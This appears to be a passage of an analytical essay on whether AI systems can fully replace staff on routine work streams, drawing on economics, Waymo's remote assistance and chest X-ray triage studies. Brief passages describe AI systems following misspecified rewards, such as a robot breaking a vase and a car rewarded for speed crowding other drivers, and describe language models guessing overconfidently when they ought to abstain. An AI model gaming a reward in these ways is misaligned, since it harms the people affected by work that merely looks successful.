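Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path after training, the robot will knock it over, since its reward takes no account of vases. A person paid by the box will walk round the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either, because the contract also has implied terms, which come from law, culture and social norms. The person can work out without being told that if they break the vase, they might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

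No designer could give the robot a complete list of these terms. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, nobody will care about the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred and breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing out all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building systems that can predict, as a person can, how a community would judge an action in a new situation.

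### Systems that learn from examples

That was in 2018, when researchers typically trained a system on one task with one reward. Language models have since learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about what people expect of each other. A current model can advise someone to carry the boxes around a vase without being given a rule about vases.

Defenders of full replacement can therefore accept all four reasons why instructions have gaps and still reject the critics' conclusion, because engineers can train a system on examples of work that nobody knows how to describe. If a firm's records include customers' messages and show who later left, a system can learn which polite questions about invoices suggest that a customer will leave. It may do this better than the experienced employee, who has seen far fewer cases. A system can decide a borderline case as a court does, by comparing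 it with earlier ones. It can handle a request that the manual omits by using what it learned from similar requests.

A system can also prompt the user to say what they want, or produce five versions of a summary in a minute so that the manager can pick one. Drafts produced this quickly make it easier for people to discover their preferences.

*Complexity and Contract* argues that when a contract is complex and one side could exploit its gaps, the best way to manage it depends on people's superior ability to recognise patterns. People were better at this because of the limits of the technology available at the time. Once machines recognise patterns as well as people do, the argument is no longer a reason to prefer people.

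The economist Daniel Susskind argues that economists should stop setting fixed limits on what machines can do, because technology has kept crossing them. Economists have defined these limits by the type of task, as Autor, Levy and Murnane did with nonroutine work, or by the human ability a task requires, such as social intelligence. Susskind would start from the assumption that machines will gradually take over more and more tasks, at a pace nobody can predict, a process he calls "task encroachment". He also thinks the old limits rested on the mistaken belief that a machine has to do a task the way a person does. One of his examples is a system that detects skin cancer after training on more than 100,000 images, without anyone having extracted a dermatologist's unspoken knowledge.

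Many newer economic models share this approach, arranging tasks along a spectrum and letting productivity and cost determine which go to machines. Susskind still expects people to keep some work, but for other reasons. It may be efficient for people to specialise in the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest, and customers may prefer a human or feel that a human ought to decide.

Susskind is right about the record, and anyone who names a task that AI will never do will probably be wrong. But task encroachment is a trend over years or decades. A firm that wants to stop checking its support desk next month can't infer from that trend how a particular system will handle the desk's requests.

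### What training still requires

Learned systems do not need a complete specification, but they do need a signal that distinguishes good work from bad. This signal may be a set of good examples to imitate, a score, or a person's verdict on finished work.

This is much less demanding than a specification, because people can recognise much that they cannot describe. The manager who could not say how to group the complaints can still pick the better of two summaries. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention techniques that infer a reward from people's behaviour or from their feedback on a sample of actions, and Polanyi's paradox does not prevent either from working.

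The signal can also have gaps. Suppose the support desk trains its system on customer ratings. An honest customer gives the system five stars for resetting a password, and so does a thief posing as a customer. The ratings are a good guide for the 980 ordinary requests but encourage the wrong action on the other 20. Fraud losses are a better signal for those 20, but the firm may not learn of them for months and will have few to train on.

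Firms have a similar problem when they pay people by results. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly without crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. A strong reward for speed may make the car worse at sharing the road, so a weaker one might work better. On a support desk, the equivalent would be a reward for closing requests quickly.

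They also suggest rewarding a system for wider business results, as if it owned the business. For example, a system that tags photographs for a social network could be scored on advertising revenue and bad publicity as well as on its tags. The score would then reflect some of the things the firm cares about but has not specified. For low-value work, though, the signal would be very faint, because a single password reset has almost no effect on a firm's annual revenue.

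The contrast between METR's results on verifiable tasks and Hong's on ordinary office work fits the idea that models do best where success is easy to check. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and tasks differed, and office work may also depend on background knowledge that any newcomer would lack.

People also often find it hard to judge whether work has succeeded. If a firm's managers disagree as often as the experts in *GDPval* did, neither software nor employees can be expected to satisfy all of them. Writing criteria for finished work, as in *MKA*, can supply much of what the instructions leave out, provided people can write such criteria for that kind of work.

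In the phone experiment by Ning and colleagues, the best agent handled underspecified instructions fairly well when the user's past behaviour revealed what was missing, but it often failed to ask about details that only the user knew. Better training in simulation may reduce this fault, because the designers know which details are missing and can reward the agent for asking about them and penalise unnecessary questions.

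A question also needs someone to answer it. If the customer can answer, as when an agent asks what time to book a table, the firm can still run the stream without staff. But if a manager has to answer, the stream is only partly automated. The same is true of drafts. A customer can choose between two versions of a birthday message, but the manager has to read the summary of complaints to find out what they wanted from it.

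Premise 2 is therefore true as the critics state it, but it no longer limits automation much. It did when programmers had to write every rule, and it still does at firms that use such software. A narrower version is still a real limit. A stream is hard to replace fully if the right way to handle some of its items depends on something the system cannot find in its instructions or records, learn from examples, or find out by asking the customer. The thief's request is such an item, because the records may not show who is writing and the thief will lie if asked.

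This limit affects ordinary low-value work less than most other work. A firm that resets a thousand passwords a month has settled what it wants from a reset and has plenty of examples of good ones, though far fewer examples of the exceptions.

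## How rare exceptions limit automation, and how they are overcome

An AI system handling a large stream of items will almost certainly meet cases nobody provided for and fail on some of them (premise 3). How much this matters depends on how many items contain such a case. Even very rare exceptions can affect most items, because an item often has many parts and each part can be unusual in its own way.

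### How small oddities add up

Engineers at one mortgage startup wanted to automate as much of loan approval as they could. A borrower has to meet a list of conditions before a lender approves a loan, such as proving their income. The engineers expected software to handle at least 90% of the conditions, weighted by how often they came up, and they were about right. But most loans still needed a person because most had something odd about them, though no single problem was common. One borrower had income from a side job or alimony, another was in the middle of repairing a roof, and another had a former spouse on the title to the house. The startup had hoped to give applicants a meaningful answer instantly, which it couldn't do if an employee had to open the file.

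Suppose a loan has n conditions and each has a probability p of being odd, independently of the others. The share of loans with at least one odd condition is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a loan has 20 independent conditions and each is odd 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is odd is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Software that handles the other 95% of conditions therefore completes only 36% of the loans. If each condition is odd 0.5% of the time, 9.5% of loans need a person.

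| Chance that a condition is odd | Share of loans that need a person (20 conditions) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

These figures are probably too high for real mortgages, because oddities tend to cluster. A divorced borrower is more likely to have both alimony and a former spouse on the title. If oddities that each occur in 5% of loans all fell on the same loans, only 5% of loans would be affected. A lender can measure its own rate by counting the past files that had at least one exception.

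Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes an MIT study in which people with relevant job experience graded AI output on thousands of text-based tasks. The models' work was just good enough to use without edits between 47% and 73% of the time, depending on the type of occupation. If the trend continues, the researchers expect a success rate of 80% to 95% on most such tasks by 2029. They compare this gradual progress to a rising tide rather than a crashing wave, and consider it good news because workers and firms will have time to adapt.

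But steady progress on the parts of a task can lead to sudden progress on the whole. If a piece of work has 20 parts that must all be right, a success rate of 80% on each part gives a flawless result about 1% of the time. At 95% the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. A firm might find a system nearly useless for years and then be able to hand over most of the work within a short period. The calculation understates the success rate of systems that check their own work and correct some of their mistakes, but the pattern is similar.

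Exceptions compound less in much low-value work because each item, such as a password reset, has few parts. If 2% of reset requests are exceptions, only 2% need special handling. The critics' argument about compounding therefore fits a mortgage better than the minor tasks that firms most want to automate.

### When the last person matters most

A car that drives itself safely on 99 trips out of 100 still needs a driver on every trip, because nobody knows in advance which trip will go wrong. It may be worth less than a tenth as much as a car that never needs a driver, since most of the value of a self-driving car comes from freeing the driver.

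By contrast, suppose the support desk's AI system correctly passes all 20 exceptions to the staff each week. The system costs $200 to run and the staff cost $100, for a total of $300. Having people handle everything would cost $5,000, so the desk saves $4,700 a week. A perfect system that needed no staff would save $4,800, only about 2% more.

The last person matters as much as they do in the car when two conditions hold. First, the firm cannot make the surroundings more predictable, as a factory does by putting every part in the same place. Second, one person cannot look after many items at once, as an attendant does at a row of self-service checkouts. The person may have to react within seconds, or may need to know a lot about an item before they can deal with any part of it.

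The mortgage startup had both difficulties with supervision. Applicants were supposed to get an instant answer, and the conditions depended on one another. For example, a lender might accept one document in place of another, but only if the borrower met another condition. To settle one odd point, an employee had to understand the whole application, and understanding it was most of the work. In contrast, a customer can usually wait ten minutes for a password, and an employee needs little background to help.

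Even on the support desk, $100 for staff is a low estimate. Twenty requests take five hours, but they don't arrive all at once, so a small firm may have to pay somebody for the whole week. A larger firm can have the same few people handle exceptions from many streams of work. The calculation also assumes that the system recognises every exception, which contradicts premise 4.

### What the last few percent cost

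A firm can reduce the number of exceptions that need a person by paying for a more accurate system. Li and colleagues estimated how quickly the cost of doing so rises. In their model, a firm that uses AI for a visual task, such as inspecting luggage, pays

[δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)]L + κ

L is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, and δ is the share of their time that depends on vision. The system takes over a share r of the visual work and costs κ to build and run. The firm therefore saves δrL − κ compared with using people alone. Greater accuracy raises both r and κ.

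The model counts the visual work as fully automated (r = 1) when the system makes no more errors than workers typically do. Below that standard, r depends on how much uncertainty the system removes:

r = (H₀ − H₁) / (H₀ − H₂)

H₀ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the picture, H₁ is the uncertainty left after the system analyzes it, and H₂ is the uncertainty left after a worker finishes the task to the usual standard. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, which for equally likely possibilities is the logarithm of their number. Suppose a zoologist must identify an animal from 260 equally likely species, the system narrows them down to three, and the zoologist then identifies the species with certainty. The system has removed (ln 260 − ln 3) / ln 260, or about 80%, of the uncertainty, so under the model's assumptions it saves 80% of the zoologist's time on the visual work.

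This assumption rests on psychological experiments in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty. It is also the assumption that fits the mortgage example least. An employee who has to read a whole loan file to settle one point saves almost no time when the software has settled the other 19. For work like that, partial automation saves much less than the model implies, and the firm may effectively be choosing between full automation and none.

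To measure the cost of accuracy, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. For sorting pictures into two categories, a small system could replace 80.4% of the visual labour, and a system with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation could replace 91.1%. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the figure from 35.1% to 75.1%. If the two-category work costs a firm $1 million a year, the larger system saves another $107,000 a year, which may not cover its added cost.

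They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. In 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people familiar with these jobs and asked how often workers typically made mistakes. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to estimate how many decisions each task involved and how many categories each decision had, and five researchers checked the estimates. The remaining inputs came from data on wages and firm sizes. The table shows how much visual work, measured by pay, would be worth automating.

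| Who shares one system | Full automation | Partial automation | Not worth automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

The gap between the two rows comes from fixed costs. Based on an IBM project, Li and colleagues estimate that building a system and maintaining it for five years costs about $3.5 million, not including data and computing. A firm would have to save roughly $800,000 a year on one task to recover that, and more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing on their own. If the firms in one narrow industry shared the cost, 96.7% of the work would be worth automating, at least in part.

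Krass quotes Martin Fleming, one of Li's co-authors, as saying that full automation is limited to "a relatively small number of tasks". That describes the single-firm results well, but when the whole economy shares a system, full automation is cheapest for nearly all the visual work in the study. Visual work is a small part of the economy, however, and even with a shared system, the tasks worth automating with computer vision would account for less than 4% of all American pay.

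The share of work that AI can take over also depends on the occupation. Systems shared across an industry could do nearly all of airport security screeners' visual work, because most of the screeners' decisions involve only a few categories. For zoologists, who have to distinguish more than 250 species, such systems could do less than half of the visual work and could not fully take over any task.

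The study's main weakness for the critics' argument is that it ignores how much harm each error does. A support system that made mistakes exactly as often as the staff would count as full automation, even if the staff's mistakes were harmless and the system's let thieves into customers' accounts. Li and colleagues mention accounting for this harm as a possible extension. Doing so would make full automation less attractive in streams where the system's mistakes tend to be the harmful ones.

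### Whether falling prices solve the problem

The single-firm results assume that a company pays engineers to adapt an image model to each task. A company that rents a general-purpose language model is closer to the second row of the table, since it shares the development cost with a huge number of other users. It still has to fit the model to its own business. Many firms face the same tricks for stealing accounts, so one developer can train a model to spot them for all of those firms. But if a firm made an unusual promise to 40 of its oldest customers, nobody else will pay to teach a model about it.

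The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen about 13-fold a year, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. The price falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Estimates also vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another.

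These figures show how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, but a model that scores 75% still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. On the support desk, a 13-fold drop in price would cut the cost of running the AI system from $200 to about $15 a week, but the firm would still lose $10,000 a week if the system mishandled all 20 exceptions.

The firm would do better to keep spending $200 and use it to buy more accuracy. It could use a stronger model, or have the system examine each request several times and compare the results. If this halved the mishandled exceptions, it would save $5,000 a week, far more than the $185 saved by paying the lower price. Cheap computing helps less if every run of the model makes the same mistake because the request contains no sign of fraud.

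Cheaper computing also doesn't lower some of the other costs. Most of the $3.5 million in Li and colleagues' estimate is for engineers and experts in the task. AI agents can now do some of the engineering, so this cost should fall too, but someone still has to find out which exceptions the business has.

### Learning the exceptions

A firm can deal with exceptions by training the system to handle them, by accepting the resulting errors where they do little harm, or by redesigning the work so that the exceptions no longer arise.

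Training has taught Waymo's driverless taxis to handle most of what happens on a city street, where mistakes can kill. In February 2026 Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, told a US senator that it had about 3,000 cars, with about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time. That is roughly one helper for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once.

When a car cannot interpret a situation, such as an oddly placed row of traffic cones, it can send a helper a question and some camera images. The helper might confirm that the road is closed or suggest a way round, but does not drive the car remotely. If something runs into the road, the car has to brake by itself.

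This division of work avoids the problem with the car that needed a driver on one trip in 100, which had to carry someone because a person might have to act within a second. Waymo trained its cars to handle urgent cases or stop, so the remaining questions could usually wait for an answer and one person could look after many cars. To remove the driver, engineers had to eliminate nearly all the exceptions that needed a fast human response, but the others could remain.

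These taxis are only partly automated under the definition of full replacement, because people help with some trips. But having 70 people answer questions does little to help a taxi driver who has lost a job.

One helper can serve many cars only if the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a helper a request to confirm this. So many requests arrived at the same time that answers were delayed, cars blocked some streets, and Waymo suspended its service. A support desk could have the same problem if a faulty software update led thousands of customers to write in with a request that was new to the system. A firm that plans its staffing around the average number of exceptions will have too few people on such a day.

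A trained system can also mishandle a familiar exception. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus, some of them after the company had changed its software to prevent this. Even when engineers know about an exception and have a written rule for it, as they do for school buses in the traffic code, they can still need several attempts to make a learned system follow the rule reliably.

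Low-value office work is in some ways easier to automate than driving. A support system can usually wait, and most of its mistakes injure nobody. But a taxi company has a strong reason to spend billions of dollars on rare cases, because the same driving system can serve every car it owns. Most firms could not justify such spending on one stream of support requests, so they will depend on what general-purpose models have already learned.

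### Redesigning the work

Firms have often removed exceptions by changing the work around the machine. When shops adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s, for instance, suppliers had to print codes on their packaging. Every product then carried its own number, so a scanner did not have to recognise a dented tin or an unfamiliar brand. Shops also needed new stock-control software and staff training.

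Such changes can take decades, as the replacement of telephone operators shows. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) examines how AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Mechanical switching dates from 1889, and AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced the last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

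AT&T seemed well placed to automate faster. It had plenty of capital, knew the technology well, and made its own equipment. It also had a strong motive, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. A town with 100 telephones has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, while a city with 100,000 has about five billion. Manual service got slower and worse as cities grew, and by the 1920s operators made up more than half of the company's workforce.

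AT&T had built the rest of its business around the people who connected calls, even though the task looks simple and repetitive. Their work affected the company's equipment, prices, accounting, billing and dealings with customers. Feigenbaum and Gross call this an "integral task", one tied to so many others that a firm cannot automate it without changing them too. They contrast it with largely separate tasks, such as washing clothes, which a machine can take over without much else having to change.

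Customers had to change as well, because AT&T removed many of the exceptions by giving them part of the operator's job. A caller could ask an operator for somebody by name, or explain what they wanted if they weren't sure whom to call, but a mechanical switch needed a number. With dial telephones, callers looked up the number and entered it themselves, so the switch received every request in the same form.

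Even after AT&T knew how to make these changes, automation spread slowly because it paid off only in larger markets. Its main benefit was limiting the growing complexity of big exchanges, and small rural exchanges had little complexity. Small places got automatic switching as the technology improved or as they grew. Li and colleagues also found that scale matters, but in their model this is because a large user can spread the fixed cost more widely, whereas at AT&T the manual work itself became harder as the market grew.

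Feigenbaum and Gross used census records and data on when cities mechanised their telephone exchanges between 1910 and 1940. They found that the number of operators fell sharply after mechanisation. AT&T employed more electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors, and each manager supervised fewer people on average. Operators no longer connected local calls in these cities by hand, but the new system needed other people to build it, repair it and inspect the service.

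AT&T is an unusual case because it was a regulated monopoly for most of this period. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that regulation explains the delay, since the company could use investment in new switches to justify higher rates. The case is also weak evidence about rare exceptions, because the main obstacle was the connection between routine calls and the rest of the business. It does show that a stream of work can look simple and separate on an organisation chart but be complex and tied to other work. For example, a firm that automates its support desk may discover that its product team had been relying on support staff to mention new faults informally.

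Language models may shorten this process because they can often adapt to a firm's existing forms and habits. For example, a current model can understand a caller who asks for the doctor, which a telephone switch could not. Firms may therefore need to redesign less than AT&T did, but they will still want to redesign work where the exceptions are dangerous and the system cannot identify them from the request.

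The support desk, for example, could stop resetting passwords and have customers sign in with a fingerprint on their phone. A thief could no longer get into an account by claiming to have forgotten a password. But some customers will lose their phones, and the desk will have to decide whether a person who cannot sign in is the customer. These requests would be rarer than password resets and harder to check.

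## Whether a system can tell when to hand over

A support desk doesn't need a list of every trick a thief might use if its AI system can tell when something is wrong with a request and pass it to a person. According to Premise 4, a system can't do this reliably. Much of the critics' argument depends on it, because gaps in a specification do little harm if the system stops whenever it reaches one.

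### The reject option

Engineers call this kind of handover a reject option. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, normally gives an answer every time, even when the answer is likely to be wrong (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*). A classifier with a reject option can also decline to answer. C. K. Chow worked out when it should decline in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

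Chow's rule compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of asking for help. If the system has a probability p of getting an item wrong, a mistake costs L, and passing the item to a person costs c, the system should act when

p × L < c

and hand over otherwise. In the textbook version a mistake costs 1, so the system answers only when it is more than 1 − c sure. It doesn't need an exact probability for this. If c is 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the system only needs to establish that it is more than 80% sure. Whether the true figure is 88% or 96% makes no difference.

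On the support desk, a person costs $5 per request and a mishandled exception costs $500, so the system should hand over any request with more than a 1% chance of being an exception. Exceptions make up 2% of all requests, so full replacement loses money on this desk, and a system that couldn't tell requests apart would have to hand them all over. To be useful, the system must identify a large group of requests with an exception rate well below 1%. If a mishandled exception cost only $100, the threshold would be 5%, and even a system that couldn't tell requests apart should keep them all.

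### What handover saves

Coverage is the share of items the system handles itself. A missed exception is an exception the system keeps, and a false alarm is an ordinary item it hands over.

Suppose the desk's system flags 16 of the 20 exceptions and 98 of the 980 ordinary requests. Staff handle those 114 requests, so coverage is 88.6%, and the system mishandles the four exceptions it missed. The weekly cost is

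$200 + 114 × $5 + 4 × $500 = $2,770

| Arrangement | Exceptions caught | False alarms | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People handle everything | 20 | – | $5,000 |
| The system hands over nothing | 0 | 0 | $10,200 |
| First detector | 16 | 98 | $2,770 |
| Better detector | 19 | 98 | $1,285 |
| Perfect detector | 20 | 0 | $300 |

Only 14% of the first detector's flags are real exceptions. A low share is hard to avoid when exceptions are rare, because the detector wrongly flags 98 of the 980 ordinary requests and correctly flags 16 of the 20 exceptions. Each false alarm costs $5, so the desk could accept almost 100 more of them to catch one more exception. However, these figures assume that staff never make mistakes, and staff who see about six ordinary requests for every real exception may stop looking closely.

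Even a fairly bad detector can be worth having. With 98 false alarms a week, using one costs less than using people alone if it catches at least 12 of the 20 exceptions. Premise 4 can therefore be true even if handover cuts the staff's work from 250 hours a week to 28.5. The critics would be right that the desk needs people, but it would need less than one full-time employee instead of more than six.

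### Exceptions that look ordinary

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes two situations in which a system should decline. In ambiguity rejection, similar items have had different right answers, as with a message that could be either a complaint or a cancellation. In novelty rejection, the system has seen few or no similar items, as with a request in a language the desk has never dealt with. Low confidence is a good sign of ambiguity. Novelty often needs a separate check of how closely the item resembles the training data, because a classifier can be very confident about an item unlike any in that data.

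A careful thief uses the same wording as honest customers, so the request is neither ambiguous nor novel. Because almost all similar requests came from honest customers, the system will have high confidence, and on average that confidence will be justified.

Suppose 500 of the desk's weekly requests are plain password resets, and four of these come from thieves who copy the usual wording exactly. Each request then has a 0.8% chance of being fraudulent. A system that estimates this chance perfectly will correctly keep all 500, because the four losses come to $2,000 and having people handle the requests would cost $2,500. With six thieves, the chance rises to 1.2% and the losses to $3,000, so the system should hand over all 500. No threshold would let it pick out the thieves, because their requests look the same as the others.

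An employee who read only the same words would do no better. To get these cases right, staff would have to do something more, such as calling the customer on the number in the firm's records. The system could do much the same by sending a code to that number. For exceptions like these, collecting another piece of evidence helps the firm more than making the system more cautious.

### Passing problems up

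Organisations relied on handover long before they had computers. Garicano (2000) explains in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* that it is costly to match each problem with somebody who knows how to solve it. Production workers therefore learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare or difficult ones to specialists, so nobody has to sort the problems beforehand.

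Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to a model of this kind. Each worker, human or AI, spends one unit of time on a problem and can solve a share z of the problems that come up. When a worker fails, a specialist spends h units of time helping. A specialist can therefore support n workers, where

h × n × (1 − z) = 1

If helping takes half as long as attempting a problem (h = 0.5) and AI agents solve 90% of problems, one person can support 20 agents. If the agents solve 99%, one person can support 200. The number of people needed per agent falls as the agents improve, but it doesn't reach zero while they fail at anything a person could solve.

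The number of people still needed depends on how much work there is. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and machines can do, so everybody stays employed. AI with about as much knowledge as today's workers moves people from routine work to harder problems. AI with as much knowledge as the specialists moves some of them back into routine work. In an extension of the model, computing power exceeds the available work, and everyone with less knowledge than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems it can't solve. A support desk is closer to the extension, since making password resets cheaper won't make customers forget more passwords.

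In that model, a specialist can solve everything that a worker can. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, instead allow people and machines to be good at different things. Machines try every problem first and refer their failures to people, who can't solve all of them either. Suppose a machine solves 80 problems out of 100, and people solve eight of the other 20. An improved machine then solves ten more, only two of which people would have solved. People now solve six of the remaining ten, so their success rate rises from 40% to 60%. Fewer problems need a person, but an hour of a person's time achieves more, and in the model wages rise.

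This benefit disappears if people can build on a machine's partial solutions well enough to solve any problem that human and machine knowledge together cover. In that case, the improved machine takes over only problems that people would have solved, and wages fall.

These models all assume that a worker who fails at a problem knows it. That is reasonable for a mechanic whose engine still won't start, or for a coding agent whose program fails its tests. But when a support system resets a password for a thief, the request closes normally and looks like a success. The models therefore assume that premise 4 is false, so they can't be evidence against it.

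### Normal chest X-rays

Hospitals have tested handover on chest X-rays, which they take in very large numbers. A normal X-ray needs little work from a radiologist, but nobody knows it is normal until somebody has read it. Some companies now sell software that reads each X-ray first. The software can clear the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest. Its sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that it flags, and its specificity is the share of normal X-rays that it clears.

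In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial tool on old chest X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and all but one of the 617 critical ones. The hospitals' original reports had picked up 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. This comparison may overstate the software's advantage, because radiologists may leave out findings they consider harmless or already know about. The software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so radiologists would still have had to read more than nine in ten of all the X-rays.

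A later Danish study, also led by Plesner, tried less cautious settings on films from 1,961 patients. According to *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the software could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable films while flagging at least 98% of the others. It made fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. But when the researchers set the software to miss exactly as many films as the radiologists had, its mistakes were more serious on average. Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's situation into account, which the software doesn't do. In Chow's terms, L is larger for the software's mistakes, so it has to be more cautious than a radiologist to do no more harm.

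The work saved in hospitals is modest because most of their patients are ill. In a Dutch study, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, software could identify half of the normal chest X-rays at an acceptable level of safety, but only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so radiologists would have had about 15% less reporting to do.

These studies used stored images, but *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial, in which software read new X-rays without affecting anybody's care. Over 12 months it read 63,083 films at five British hospital sites and classed 12,422 of them, or 20%, as normal. Expert reviewers found that 31 of its misses were clinically significant. Storey and colleagues give this as 0.05% of all films, but the more relevant figure for a patient whose film was classed as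 normal is about one in 400. Most of the misses involved faint or overlapping lesions, which can make an abnormal film look normal.

Radiologists miss things too. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 films with the reports radiologists had already written and found 5,289 apparent discrepancies. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of these as relevant misses, or about one for every 700 films. The true number was probably higher, since the software would have overlooked some. This rate isn't directly comparable with Storey's one in 400, which covers only films that the software cleared. Only about one flag in 150 led to a confirmed miss, which shows how many false alarms a search for rare errors can produce.

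In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues reviewed 11 studies, including the first Danish one, and concluded that the technology is ready for clinical use. But the largest studies show that results vary greatly.

| Country and patients | Films | Share of films cleared | Share of abnormal films missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% |
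| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% |
| Russia, general population | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.1% |

The Indian software classified 99.9% of the films correctly but missed a third of the abnormal ones. When exceptions are this rare, a system can have high accuracy and high coverage and still be bad at recognizing the exceptions, which it must do to hand them over. The Russian study has the most impressive result, and Vasilev and colleagues describe it as the only large study under real-world conditions. However, it comes from Vasilev's own group, and it reports no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal films, which is surprising for a screening test. Only two of the 11 studies followed new patients as they came in.

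In 2026 a few places let software clear X-rays, but radiologists still read most of them. Oxipit's ChestLink is certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical imaging company, announced in April that it had bought Oxipit. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups so that healthy patients can go home quickly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Oxipit (2025) also announced a pilot in Norway.

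Elsewhere the software mostly changes the order in which people work. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore clinic where doctors can act immediately on an X-ray that the software labels normal, but a radiologist still reports on it by the next day. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), in England, introduced chest X-ray software in August as decision support for the staff who write the reports.

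Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British hospitals cannot let AI report X-rays alone, because regulations require a human to sign off every report. They also point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal film, and that a patient with a normal film may still need further care. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, for example, may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. They suggest that if the law changed, radiologists could check the software by reading a random selection of the films it cleared. This would not be full replacement, because radiologists would still read some of the films.

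Radiologists disagree about how far to automate chest X-rays. One argues in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that autonomous reading would need continuous checks for drift (a loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change), and that reliable methods for this don't exist. In a debate that Klenske reports, the radiologist Saurabh Jha argued that hospitals should fully automate chest X-rays because they are so common. He thinks they are now largely used for routine checks, such as confirming that a procedure has worked, rather than for diagnosis. His argument applies the defenders' second argument to medicine, since it depends on each X-ray mattering less than people assume.

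### How well language models judge their own answers

X-ray software produces a score that its makers can compare with the right answers for thousands of films. The systems firms want to use on support desks are mostly language models, whose confidence is harder to interpret. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers grade models encourages overconfidence. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets the best score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then improves the expected score only above that threshold, as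 in Chow's rule. The support desk needs its system to be 99% sure, so a wrong answer there should lose 99 points.

An accuracy score doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. In figures that OpenAI published with the paper, its model o4-mini answered 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the rest. The older model was slightly more accurate, but the newer one would be much safer in a workplace where someone can take over the questions it declines.

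Models that reason better are not necessarily better at judging when to stop. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 20 models questions they should have declined to answer, such as ones that left out necessary information or rested on a false assumption. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it by 24% on average. Careful instructions helped somewhat. Companies have since replaced the models in both of these studies, but the agents in Ning and colleagues' 2026 phone experiment were also poor at judging when to ask the user for help.

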